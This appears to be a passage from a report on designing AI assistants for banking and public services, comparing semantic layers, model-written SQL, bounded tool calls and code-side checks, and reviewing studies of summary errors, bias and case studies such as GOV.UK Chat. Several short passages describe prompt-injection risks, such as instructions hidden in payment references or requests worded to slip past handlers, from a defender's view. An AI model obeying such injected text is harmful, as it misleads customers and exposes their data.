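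### Model-written SQL and predefined metrics

Many companies put a semantic layer between the model and their database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines this layer as a formal mapping from business terms to tables. The mapping specifies how to calculate each metric and which tables and filters a query may combine. When the software enforces the mapping, the model might choose "card spending" and "by month", and code writes the SQL. This applies the bounded-parameters design, rather than free querying, to a whole company's data.

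Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell such software. dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, and two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared it with model-written SQL. They used 11 questions about a fictional insurance company and ran each one 20 times:

| Database and method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original tables, model writes SQL | 64.5% | 64.5% |
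| Original tables, semantic layer | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Added tables, model writes SQL | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Added tables, semantic layer | 98.2% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer answered eight of the eleven questions correctly every time. It never got the other three right because it could not express the long chain of joins they needed. Codex wrote its own SQL and got those three right every time, while Sonnet did so 70 per cent of the time. *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (dbt Labs, 2026) cautions that such successes reflect whether the model happened to write correct SQL. Still, a customer whose question no handler covers would probably prefer a system that can try to answer it.

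Closing the gap took three extra tables, which a language model designed. These tables also helped the models that wrote their own SQL, so part of the improvement came from better-organised data.

Ganz and Perigaud emphasise that when model-written SQL fails, it tends to produce a plausible wrong number, while the semantic layer returns an error. This is an advantage, but Ganz and Perigaud guarantee a correct query only if the model picks the right metric and categories, so a permitted but wrong choice can still go unnoticed.

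Five months later, *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reported 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same questions, without the extra tables. Muller-Molina wrote it for Bodo, which makes PyDough, a query language in which the links between tables are already defined. Bodo's software analyzes the database in advance, then has a model write several queries for each question and compares their results. This took about 11 model calls and 1.5 cents per question. Over 20 runs, the model wrote an average of 11 different queries per question, yet the answers were always right, so repeatable answers don't require identical queries. But the 11 questions were already public, and Bodo used a different model than dbt Labs did, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from PyDough.

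A third vendor, Cube, tested a method weaker than its own product. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models a short document of definitions but did not enforce it. On 99 questions about retail data, accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5 per cent to 67.7–68.7 per cent. The document prevented some large errors. Without it, models often added up daily counts of the same stock and got totals about 1,000 times too high. Even with the definitions, the models got nearly a third of the questions wrong.

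Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested what enforcement adds. Pillai is a data architect at the car-services company Cox Automotive. His system, GROUND, gives the model definitions and the user's access rule, then checks each query before running it. If a query fails, the model can revise it up to three times or decline to answer. He used Claude Opus 4.8 and 100 questions about invented car dealers:

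| Measure | Table structure only | Definitions added | GROUND |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct results | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Questions with an access violation | 78% | 35% | 0% |
| Tokens per question | 2,140 | 6,102 | 10,714 |
| Seconds per question | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The zero in the first column overstates that model's weakness, because the model had no information showing, for example, that "service revenue" covers only completed retail work at active dealers. The two simpler systems also broke an access rule that they had not been given. Pillai's second test measured accuracy more fairly, using real US vehicle-safety data and 40 answers that he had written independently of the definitions. The three systems scored 65, 68 and 100 per cent.

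In a harder test with four models, GROUND again prevented every access violation, but its accuracy depended heavily on the model. With Llama-3.3-70B, 25 per cent of its results were correct, compared with an average of 32 per cent for two simpler systems without the checks. Pillai concludes that governance makes a weak model safe but doesn't make it smart.

Weak models can answer more accurately with functions designed for particular questions than by writing SQL. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their answers were fully correct 33 per cent of the time when they wrote SQL, 85 per cent with purpose-built functions and 31 per cent with generic functions. With the purpose-built functions, the smallest model's correct answers rose from 6 to 42 out of 51. A bank that wants to use a cheap model may therefore gain accuracy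 by limiting it to such functions, provided they are designed well.

### When limits help the model finish

Limits can also help a model complete a task. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested an assistant for a customer-records application. It could take six actions, such as creating a client. Each action had a typed contract that specified which inputs it accepts, who may use it, and how code checks and carries out the request. The assistant attempted 25 tasks with all its safeguards on, then again with three switched off: the filter that hides forbidden actions, the check on inputs, and the request for the user's approval. It completed 23 tasks with all the safeguards on. With the three off, it completed 17 and made two changes to the wrong client's records.

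Sohail and Haider attribute this result to specific error messages, which guide the model. When a user asked for a new client called Acme, the check reported that the email address and telephone number were missing. The model asked the user for them and finished after one more exchange. Without the check, the model received only "Failed to create client" and guessed values until its third attempt succeeded.

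This explains the difference in speed better than the difference in completed tasks, because both versions completed every task that had missing details. The gap in completed tasks came mainly from ambiguous names and multi-step requests. With limits, the assistant completed three-quarters of the tasks with ambiguous names and two-thirds of the multi-step tasks. Without limits, it completed none of them safely. When a name was ambiguous, the code returned a list of matching clients, which is also a specific message, but in the multi-step tasks a person approved the plan. People stepped in on 8 of the 25 tasks with limits and on none without, so human help accounts for some of the improvement.

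The evidence is thin. Sohail and Haider tested their own system in one application, with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and one trial per task. They switched off all three safeguards together, so they cannot tell which one mattered most. Both versions chose from the same six actions, so they did not test a model that could query freely. The bank's model only reads records, but many of the test tasks created or changed them, and a wrong change to a client's record may go unnoticed for months.

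The bank can still apply the lesson with a small change to the `payments` function. If the model requests a month outside the permitted range, the function should return the available months instead of "invalid call". The model can then correct its request or tell the customer that the app covers only the last 12 months.

### A decision with numbers

As an invented example, suppose the bank's customers ask 100 questions. Handlers can answer 80 of them with 95 per cent accuracy, while bounded parameters can answer 95 of them with 88 per cent accuracy.

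| Design | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handlers | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Bounded parameters | 83.6 | 11.4 | 5 |

Count each right answer as a gain of 1, each wrong answer as a cost of *w* and each refusal as zero. Handlers are better when:

76 − 4w > 83.6 − 11.4w

This simplifies to 7.4w > 7.6, or *w* greater than about 1.03, so handlers are the better choice once a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good. If the customer asks when a payment is due, a wrong date could cost her a late fee, so *w* is well above 1. If she asks for the name of a restaurant, she will probably spot a mistake at once, so *w* may be below 1.

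Refusals should carry some penalty, because customers give up or telephone the bank. If the penalty is 0.25 per refusal, handlers win only when *w* is above about 1.5. Accuracy matters even more. With no penalty for refusals, but a better model that raises the accuracy of bounded parameters from 88 to 92 per cent, *w* has to exceed about 3.2. The bank should therefore measure accuracy on its own customers' questions, and do so again whenever it changes the model.

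### Mixed designs

The bank can also combine the two, using handlers for the 80 questions they cover and bounded parameters for the next 15. If the model gets 88 per cent of those 15 right, the total is 89.2 right and 5.8 wrong, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than bounded parameters give alone. But the 15 are likely to be unusual questions, and the model may do worse on them. If it gets 10 right and 5 wrong, answering them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as a right one does good. The calculation also assumes that the software always correctly identifies which questions the handlers cover.

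Ganz and Perigaud recommend a similar division, with a semantic layer for figures that have to be right and model-written SQL for exploration. Adaptive-RAG saves time by sorting questions. It sent 9 per cent to the fastest route, 53 per cent to the middle one and 38 per cent to the slowest, which works out at about 12 seconds per question instead of 27. But sorting has to take less work than it avoids, and according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, there is still no sorting method that takes little work and is right more often than a fixed rule.

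The bank has to check the security of the looser route, because an attacker will try to word a request so that it misses the handlers and reaches the `payments` function. If the bank wants only a handler to supply loan decisions, that function must have no access to them. If the handler for a sensitive question fails, the software should not pass the question to the looser route.

Sometimes the bank can let the model trigger a second fetch without letting it choose the data. The model receives the six totals and returns either a description or the word "insufficient". If it returns "insufficient", code fetches one more set of data that a programmer chose in advance, such as the payments in the category that rose most. The model can then explain the £385, but it cannot request last summer's travel payments this way.

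A mixed design can also change over time. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson of Imprint describes using a model to tidy a chat channel where programmers post code changes for review. The model read the last ten messages, checked the status of each change and marked the ones already merged. It usually worked, but it sometimes marked unmerged changes as merged, so nobody reviewed them. Larson's team added a second kind of workflow, in which ordinary code controls the steps and calls a model only where a programmer has asked for one. The team still starts every workflow with the model in control and rewrites it as code if it proves unreliable or slow.

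He adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can almost always do the rewriting in one attempt. Handlers therefore take less work to write, though someone still has to review and maintain them. *Progressive Crystallization* goes further, extracting fixed workflows from records of what agents did successfully. A bank could similarly let a model explore invented accounts, then turn the useful queries into handlers before any customer sees them.

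After launch, the bank can use the questions it declines to decide which handlers to add. If 300 of 2,000 declined questions in a month are about refunds, a refund handler is probably worth writing, while three questions about weekend spending may not justify one. The log is incomplete, because a customer who gets one refusal may never ask again, and a question sent to the wrong handler isn't recorded as declined. A button labelled "This didn't answer my question" would catch some of these cases.

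## Can the model mislead about data it was rightly given?

A customer can usually tell when the app has answered the wrong question, and a button lets her report it. She is less likely to notice when the app answers the right question but misdescribes her figures. Limits on retrieval do not prevent this, because the comparison handler can send the model the right six totals and the model can still mislead her about her spending.

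### Five errors on one bill

Between March and April, the customer's travel spending rose by £385, groceries by £20 and everything else by £30. A model that received these figures could misdescribe them in at least five ways:

| Error | What the model might write | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "Travel rose by £358." | The rise was £385. |
| Omitted item | "You spent £50 more on groceries and other items." | This is true, but it leaves out travel. |
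| Misplaced emphasis | "Your spending rose across the board, from groceries to travel." | Each category did rise, but travel accounts for nearly all of the increase. |
| Invented cause | "You took a holiday." | The totals contain no holiday. |
| Tone that changes with the customer | "Travel was higher this month" to one customer, "You need to watch your spending" to another | Both customers have the same figures. |

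The invented cause might be true, but a flight and a hotel could also mean a business trip or a funeral, and a cheerful remark about her holiday would then be hurtful as well as wrong. An attacker could deliberately cause any of the five errors by hiding instructions in a payment reference, but a model can also make them without an attacker.

Access control detects none of these five errors, because it compares a request for data with the user's rights. If A(u) is the data that user *u* may see, access control ensures that the selected data S are part of A(u). The errors arise later, in the text that the model writes about S. All six totals belong to this customer, so the access check passes before the model writes anything. The £358 isn't anyone's private record, and the holiday isn't in any table that a rule could protect. An omission shows the customer less than she may see, which no access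 rule forbids.

### Moving the analysis into code

Cheng and colleagues at Eight Sleep, a sleep-technology company, tested their sleep tool for wrong numbers and unsupported causes. The tool works much like the bank's comparison button. Its code compares a night with the user's baseline and chooses which measure to report by a fixed rule. It also allows a possible cause, such as alcohol, only if the user's log contains evidence for it. A single model call then turns the results into prose.

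The researchers tested this design on 280 nights from 20 users, with six models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with two designs in which the model did all the work in one call. In the simpler one, the model received the raw data and the rules. In the other, it also received tidy tables, worked examples and an instruction to keep to the numbers supplied. The error rates below are averages over the six models:

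| Design | Unsupported numbers | Wrong measure chosen | Unsupported cause | Cost per night with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code analyses, model writes | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.2 cents |
| Model does everything, rules only | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% | 5.4 cents |
| Model does everything, with examples | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% | 1.9 cents |

The first column is the share of numerical claims that did not match the data, and the next two are shares of all outputs. In one number error, the output put the user's sleep at 1 hour 38 minutes below their average, when the difference was 1 hour 9 minutes. Worked examples greatly reduced unsupported causal claims but hardly affected the number errors.

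In the paper's results table, the version with examples was slightly cheaper than the design with code for every model, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the design with code costs less than both alternatives. For a bank, the comparison between models is more useful. With code doing the analysis, GPT-5 nano cost 0.05 cents a night and got 0.4 per cent of its numbers wrong. Sonnet 4.6, doing the analysis itself with examples, cost nearly 40 times as much and got 14.9 per cent wrong.

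Cheng and colleagues then gave one step at a time back to a model and left the others in code:

| Step given to a model | Unsupported numbers | Wrong measure chosen | Unsupported cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Comparing the night with the baseline | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Choosing the measure to report | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Listing possible causes | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
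| Packing the facts for the final call | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |

Each step mostly produced its own kind of error, except that bad comparisons also led to bad choices of measure. The last row is the least expected, because nearly 5 per cent of the numbers in the final text were wrong even though code had already computed and chosen every fact and the model only had to restate them for the final call. The larger model also gave unsupported causes more often, in 43.6 per cent of outputs for Sonnet 4.6 against 10.3 per cent for GPT-5 nano, perhaps because a more fluent model offers explanations more readily. The version in which the model restates the facts cost 6.1 cents a night with Sonnet, almost three times the price of leaving that step in code.

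Some of these scores measure agreement with the company's own rules. A measure counts as "wrong" if the rule would not have chosen it, though a doctor might have preferred it. A cause counts as "supported" if the user logged it, but the logged drink did not necessarily cause the bad night. When the code chooses the measure, it applies the same rule used for scoring, so the 0 per cent is largely a result of the design. This objection applies less to the number errors, because a subtraction has a right answer.

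Dates show the same pattern. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes a system in which a model finds a phrase such as "11 mos" in a doctor's note and matches it to a test, and code calculates the number of days from the visit date. On types of test absent from the model's training data, the system scored 0.986 out of 1 for matching tests with their dates, with no errors in the day counts. A LLaMA-3 model trained on the same notes did the whole task itself and scored 0.510, even on types of test included in its training. According to the paper, a model with a calculator would recover most of the difference. The bank could therefore let the model request a subtraction, as long as code performs it.

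### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to study than wrong numbers, because a summary can omit something important without containing a false sentence. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) addressed this by comparing summaries of texts that differed only in the person's gender. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the gender changed, and had four models summarise both versions at six length settings. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024, and the other two were older.

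Gemma's summaries differed significantly between men and women, while Llama 3's did not. One Gemma summary reported that a man had gone to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary of the same record with a woman's name mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. On average the gap was modest, with words for physical health appearing 15,065 times in the men's summaries and 14,391 times in the women's. But a care manager reads one summary at a time, and a woman whose summary leaves out her chest infection may wait longer for help. Rickman raises this possibility but did not test how managers decide.

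He also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record. The models invented a term 18 times out of about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences therefore came mainly from omissions, and a checker that looked only for false diagnoses would have passed nearly all of its summaries.

The two newer models are small and more than two years old. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material, so a clean result on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Most of the evidence on more recent systems concerns decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of the results from five proprietary models. It also cites an audit that used patients' actual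 outcomes and found harmful changes linked to homelessness and psychiatric history but not to race. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can also appear in the explanation while the answer stays the same, for example when a model adds an assumption about a patient's lifestyle. Similarly, two bank customers could both get the correct figure of £385, but only one might also get a remark about impulse buying.

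Backend selection gives some protection here. The packet for the comparison button contains no name, age, gender or postcode, so the model has no personal details to adjust its tone to. With bounded parameters, the merchants in a list of payments may suggest who the customer is. A typed question can also reveal this in any design, unless code removes the question before the model writes. A tester can check whether the tone changes with the customer by keeping the amounts fixed, changing the names and merchants, and comparing many answers, since a model's wording varies from run to run anyway.

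The order of the data may also matter. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) found that 5.94 per cent of summaries gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source text. The bank's query sorts categories alphabetically, which puts travel last. Code could easily put the largest change first, although an effect found in long interviews and product reviews may not occur in a table of six totals. The same study found that 21.86 per cent of summaries changed the tone of the source. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open models, and used another model to judge the tone, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

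Software cannot yet reliably find omissions in ordinary prose. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes replacing one fact in the source, such as a £385 rise, with other facts of the same type, and measuring how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes under a language model. If the summary used the fact, its probability should fall. However, harmless rewording of the source also changes the probability. With an adjustment for this, the method scored between 0.591 and 0.624 on 80 pairs of summaries, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

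The bank has an easier problem because its data are structured. Code can determine that travel rose most and reject any description that does not mention travel. A description that mentions travel only in its last line would still pass this check.

### Claims broader than the data

Two months of totals can support "Your travel spending was higher in April" but not "You spend a lot on travel," which describes a habit. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of research papers. They counted three changes: dropping the limits on whom a finding covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one case, researchers had reported that a procedure on leg veins was safe and feasible in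 a group of patients with no conventional surgical option, and DeepSeek's summary called it a safe and effective treatment for such patients.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 drew broad conclusions in their summaries of medical abstracts more often than the abstracts themselves did. The difference was 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. For the Claude models, it ranged from −1 to 20 points. The researchers also compared several models with experts who summarise articles for doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

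Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies often increased the excess. DeepSeek's rose from 26 to 67 points and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. A bank that adds "be accurate" to its prompt should therefore test whether it helps with its own model.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and some of the changes they counted are slight, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". The models they tested also predate 2026. A later survey gives a possible reason for the pattern. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate scientific claims. The models rated claims without a quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", as broader and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher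 than most scientists did. The survey did not measure how often these models overgeneralise when they write, but it suggests that the bank's customers may read "travel pushes up your bill" more broadly than the programmer who approved the wording.

### How faithful are current models?

The error rate depends so much on the task that a single percentage for current models would mislead. In the sleep study, Sonnet 4.6 got 0.4 per cent of its numbers wrong when code had done the analysis and up to 24.2 per cent when it had not. These rates cover only claims with numbers in them, so they exclude sentences such as "you seem to have had a stressful week".

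*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) reports far worse results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote autobiographical scenes for 60 days in a real person's life. Given only a template and a quotation for each day, both models wrote scenes that failed a check against the person's records on all 60 days. In another test, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from the records and was told to use only corroborated material and to admit when it did not know. Its scenes still failed on 83.3 per cent of the days.

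The bank should expect a far lower rate than this, because a memoir needs vivid detail that few records contain. But the bank's prompt can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the prompt is "Explain why the bill rose", the model has only six totals from which to supply a reason. It can answer "State which category rose most and by how much" from the data.

### Safeguards and their gaps

One way to prevent wrong numbers is to stop the model writing them. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had models write sentences with placeholders, which code then filled from the data. For the bank, the model might return:

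```
Your bill rose by {total_change}.
Travel accounts for {travel_change} of the increase.
```

Code inserts £435 and £385, so the model cannot miswrite £385 as £358. It can still pick the wrong placeholder, but even the models of 2023 rarely did. In 20 summaries of basketball games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each chose the right field more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The method sometimes made answers worse. On 32 finance questions without worked examples, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94 to 66 per cent, and GPT-4's from 94 to 88. The drop would probably be smaller with newer models.

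Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a placeholder can still be wrong. "Your bill fell by {total_change}" would display the correct amount, £435, but the sentence would be false because the bill rose. The bank can prevent this mistake by having code supply the whole phrase "rose by £435". If code supplies enough such phrases, the result is a conventional template, which is accurate but reads stiffly.

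If the model does write figures itself, code can extract each one and check that it appears in the packet. This would catch £358, and the app could then show the table without a description. A simple check would pass "Groceries rose by £385", because £385 is in the packet, so a better one also checks that the figure belongs to the category named beside it. Words are harder to check. "Travel more than quadrupled" is true but contains no digits, and "about £400" may or may not be close enough. For medical manuscripts, *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* describes checks that can halt the work at each stage. It also warns that a model reviewing its own text shares the blind spots that produced the error, which is a reason to compare figures in code rather than ask the model whether they are right.

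For text whose exact wording matters, the model can return a passage's label and let code print the passage. Suppose the customer asks whether the bank charges for using her card abroad. The model picks a clause from the card's terms, and the app displays it word for word. This avoids the copying mistakes that smaller models still make. But if purchases abroad are free under one clause and the next makes an exception for cash withdrawals, quoting only the first would mislead her. The bank can store a clause and its exceptions as one passage so the model cannot select one without the other. The model's own sentence introducing the quotation could still contradict it.

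Code can also attach required caveats. If the customer has pending payments, the app prints "Pending payments are not included" below the description, whatever the model has written. Users will soon stop reading a caveat that appears on every screen, so code should print it only when it applies. The caveat doesn't correct any false statements in the description above it.

Finally, the app can show the source table beside the text, as the comparison screen does. The customer can then see that travel rose by £385 even if the model omitted it, though she may not look. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball summaries against tables of statistics, with and without links from each number to its source. The links made people 20 per cent faster and slightly more confident, but no better at finding errors. The participants were also looking for mistakes and earned a reward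 for each correct answer, whereas a bank customer may only glance at the screen.

A professional reviewer has more reason to check. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a page where clinicians review drafts about their patients, with each section of text next to its supporting charts. A bank could give staff who handle complaints a similar page.

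### When the backend leaves something out

All these safeguards assume that the selected data are right. Suppose the customer cancelled her hotel and got £195 back in April, and the comparison handler counts payments but ignores refunds. Every April total for travel used so far would then be too high:

| | Refunds left out | Refunds included |
|---|---:|---:|
| April travel | £505 | £310 |
| Increase in travel | £385 | £190 |
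| April bill | £1,675 | £1,480 |
| Increase in the bill | £435 | £240 |
| Travel's share of the increase | 89% | 79% |

The model writes that the bill rose by £435, of which travel accounts for £385. This description matches the selected data but overstates the increase in her bill by £195. Placeholders would reproduce the error, the number check would pass, and the table beside the text would show the same wrong totals. The unchanged-prompt test could also miss the error.

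Bounded parameters would not help, because the template behind the `payments` function reads only card payments. Looser retrieval has an advantage here, because a model that could query freely might find the refunds table, but only if it searched beyond card payments.

A more dependable check compares the handler's total with the customer's bill, which the bank's billing system presumably calculates with different code. If the handler's April total is £1,675 and the bill is £1,480, the app can withhold the model's description and report the £195 difference to a programmer. The check fails if both systems use the same faulty query.

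The backend also frames an answer, even when its data are complete, because a programmer chooses which comparison the customer sees. The handler compares April with March, when she spent little on travel. If her average bill over the past year were £1,400, an equally correct comparison would put April's £1,480 only £80 above average, and the bill would look ordinary.

Labels can have a similar effect. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Chinese news, found that a headline's framing changed how models from four families judged the severity of a story and how misleading it was. A field called "overspend" might likewise lead to a sterner description than one called "change", even if both held the same number.

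The bank may also have an interest in how the data is framed. Suppose the £30 rise in "Other" is the bank's own late-payment charge. If the handler groups charges under "Other", the model doesn't receive this detail and can't mention it, however faithfully it describes the data. Customers never see the handler's query, and an auditor who checks only whether descriptions match their data would miss the omission.

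### Stating the limits in the data

The proper repair for the missing refund is to subtract it. But any handler will leave something out, and code can record the omissions in the packet:

```
"coverage": {
    "period": "1 March to 30 April",
    "included": "card payments",
    "not_included": ["refunds", "pending payments"],
    "refunds_found": 1,
    "pending_found": null,
    "rows_dropped_by_limit": 0
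}
```

Here `refunds_found` is 1 because code counted the refunds even though the totals ignore them. `null` means nobody checked for pending payments, while 0 would mean code had checked and found none. If the field were empty, the model might report that there are no pending payments. The clinical drafts in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* also mark gaps in the data, so a clinician doesn't mistake a missing blood-pressure reading for a normal one.

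The coverage note lets the model qualify its description, but the model may leave the qualification out. Code should therefore print the important parts of the note itself, for example as a heading: "Card payments before refunds. You had one refund in this period." The code can also use the note to choose a different answer. For instance, if the row limit has dropped any payments, the app should not show a total.

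Access rules can make the data incomplete too. When the user is allowed to see only some of the data her question covers, Ahmed says the system can refuse, ask her to narrow the question, or return the permitted part with an explicit explanation. On a shared business account, an explanation such as "Three payments by your colleague are hidden" would reveal that the payments exist. "This total covers only payments you can view" is safer and still tells her that the total may be incomplete.

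Ahmed also recommends testing each stage separately. To test the description, a tester can supply a packet with known contents and a known gap, then check whether the answer reflects both. The refund needs a different test, which starts from the customer's real bill and works back to the packet.

A coverage note can list only the gaps that somebody at the bank knows about. If the customer paid for her flight home with another bank's card, no query on this bank's database will find the payment, and the app will understate the cost of her trip. The heading can at least read "Spending on your cards with us".

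## How is the work divided in health care, banking and public services?

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, has an assistant called Fargo in its mobile app. A model identifies what the customer wants, and the bank's own systems handle the customer's data. Because the model never receives the customer's records, it cannot misdescribe them. The UK government and Stanford's hospitals let a model write the answers, so they had to decide how much information to give it.

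### Fargo interprets but does not describe

The main account of Fargo's design is a 2025 interview with Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, in VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*. If the customer speaks, software first turns her speech into text. The bank's systems then use a small language model to help detect personal details, which they remove or replace with stand-ins. The text goes to a larger model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, only after this step. The larger model returns the customer's intent and any "entities" she mentioned, such as a savings account. The bank's code then puts the real details back, calls the internal services and does the calculations.

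Wells Fargo has separately said that Fargo uses Dialogflow, Google's conversational software, to understand what customers want to do. That supports Mehta's account of the model's role. Mehta is the only source for the claims about how the bank protects the data.

The "Compare with last month" button identifies the customer's request, and the model describes the result. Fargo instead uses the model to identify the request and code to present the result. The intent works like a choice of handler, and an entity works like a bounded parameter. If a customer asked why a card bill was higher, a model in this role might return the intent "compare card spending" and the entity "this month". Code would then fetch the six totals and show them in a table or a prewritten sentence. The model would never receive the totals or the payment references, so it could not turn £385 into £358 or be misled by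 a reference that a stranger had written.

With any fixed menu of requests, the model can pick the wrong one, or the customer can ask something no programmer foresaw. The detector must also catch every name and account number to keep personal information from reaching the large model, as the article's headline promises. VentureBeat gives no figure for how often it misses one.

Fargo handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024, up from 21.3 million in 2023. These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how often Fargo understood the request, and no accuracy results accompany them. A customer who has to rephrase a question may even add to the count.

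Citi had similar worries about invented answers and sensitive data, so it kept its models away from customers and used them to assist staff. Wells Fargo also gives models more freedom in internal work. In one project, a group of agents retrieved 15 years of archived loan documents, extracted their contents, matched them with the bank's records and did calculations. A person reviewed the final output and could catch errors.

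### Rasa makes the description optional

Rasa sells software for building customer-service assistants. Its documentation describes a system called CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models). The model turns the customer's message into commands, such as starting, stopping or resuming a flow. A flow is a business process, such as replacing a lost card, that the company has set out step by step. Code runs the flow, and by default the assistant sends prewritten replies. The main exception is a command that searches a knowledge base and answers through retrieval-augmented generation.

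A company can add a second model call that rewords a prewritten reply to suit the conversation. In an example from Rasa's *How LLM Chatbot Architecture Works* (2025), a database check finds a delivery date, and the model tells the customer that her package should arrive tomorrow. Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser* explains that developers can switch rewording on for individual replies. A bank could therefore have the model reword greetings but not replies that state interest rates. Rewording is off by default for a company's own replies but on for Rasa's built-in ones, such as the offer to help with something else.

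Rewording doesn't change which flow runs, but it brings back some of the risks Fargo avoids. Rasa warns that the model may slightly alter the meaning of a reply or lose its bullet points. The prompt also includes the customer's message, so the model may follow an instruction in it. Context minimisation, one of the patterns against prompt injection, would delete that message, but the rephraser needs it to sound responsive. The prompt leaves out the details that Rasa stores separately during a conversation, but an amount the assistant has already stated can still appear in the conversation history.

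Rasa's documentation contains no error rates for the rephraser. But a company can easily limit the harm from errors, because an approved reply exists before the model runs. If the rephraser has changed a figure or date, code can send the original.

### GOV.UK Chat answers from public pages

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government guidance on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. It became available in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The official record of its design, *GOV.UK Chat* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, October 2025), describes the version the government was testing at the time.

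For GOV.UK Chat, code starts with more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages and removes kinds of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. It splits the remaining 100,000 or so pages into roughly 700,000 passages. Code rejects any user question that contains a telephone number, an email address or a card number. For other questions, a search finds the passages closest in meaning. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that code re-ranks the results to favour current and relevant types of document. The model receives the question and the passages and writes an answer, which another model call checks before the user sees it.

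The user's wording affects the search, but the model does not choose the passages. It does choose a response strategy from a fixed set, which covers greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service says that the topics are too varied for even small fixes for specific queries, so writing a handler for each question would be impractical.

Keeping the source passages confidential matters less than it does at a bank, because an attacker who extracted them all would have only public web pages. The questions people ask are more sensitive. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains that signing in links a person's questions into a conversation history, and DSIT says the service keeps questions and answers for 12 months. The check for personal data catches a card number, but not a sentence about a divorce or an unpaid debt.

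A wrong answer about a tax deadline or a benefit could cost someone money, so accuracy is the main concern. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent, and that the assistant now answers 88 per cent of in-scope questions. If the 90 per cent applies to the questions it answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions it would answer about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered.

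Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. A partial answer can still do harm, for example if it explains how to claim a benefit but omits the deadline. The published figures do not separate serious errors from minor ones.

Users were less enthusiastic than the accuracy score might suggest. In the survey of app users, 73 per cent found the assistant useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, which is probably 33 and 29 of the 45 people whose responses the app study analysed. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. They would seem faster if the app displayed the text as the model writes it, but the Government Digital Service would first have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because they now examine a finished answer.

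Some limited outside evidence comes from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which asked the assistant common tax questions in May 2026. The group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* says some results were encouraging and others revealed limitations, and warns that using only official guidance does not make an answer accurate or complete.

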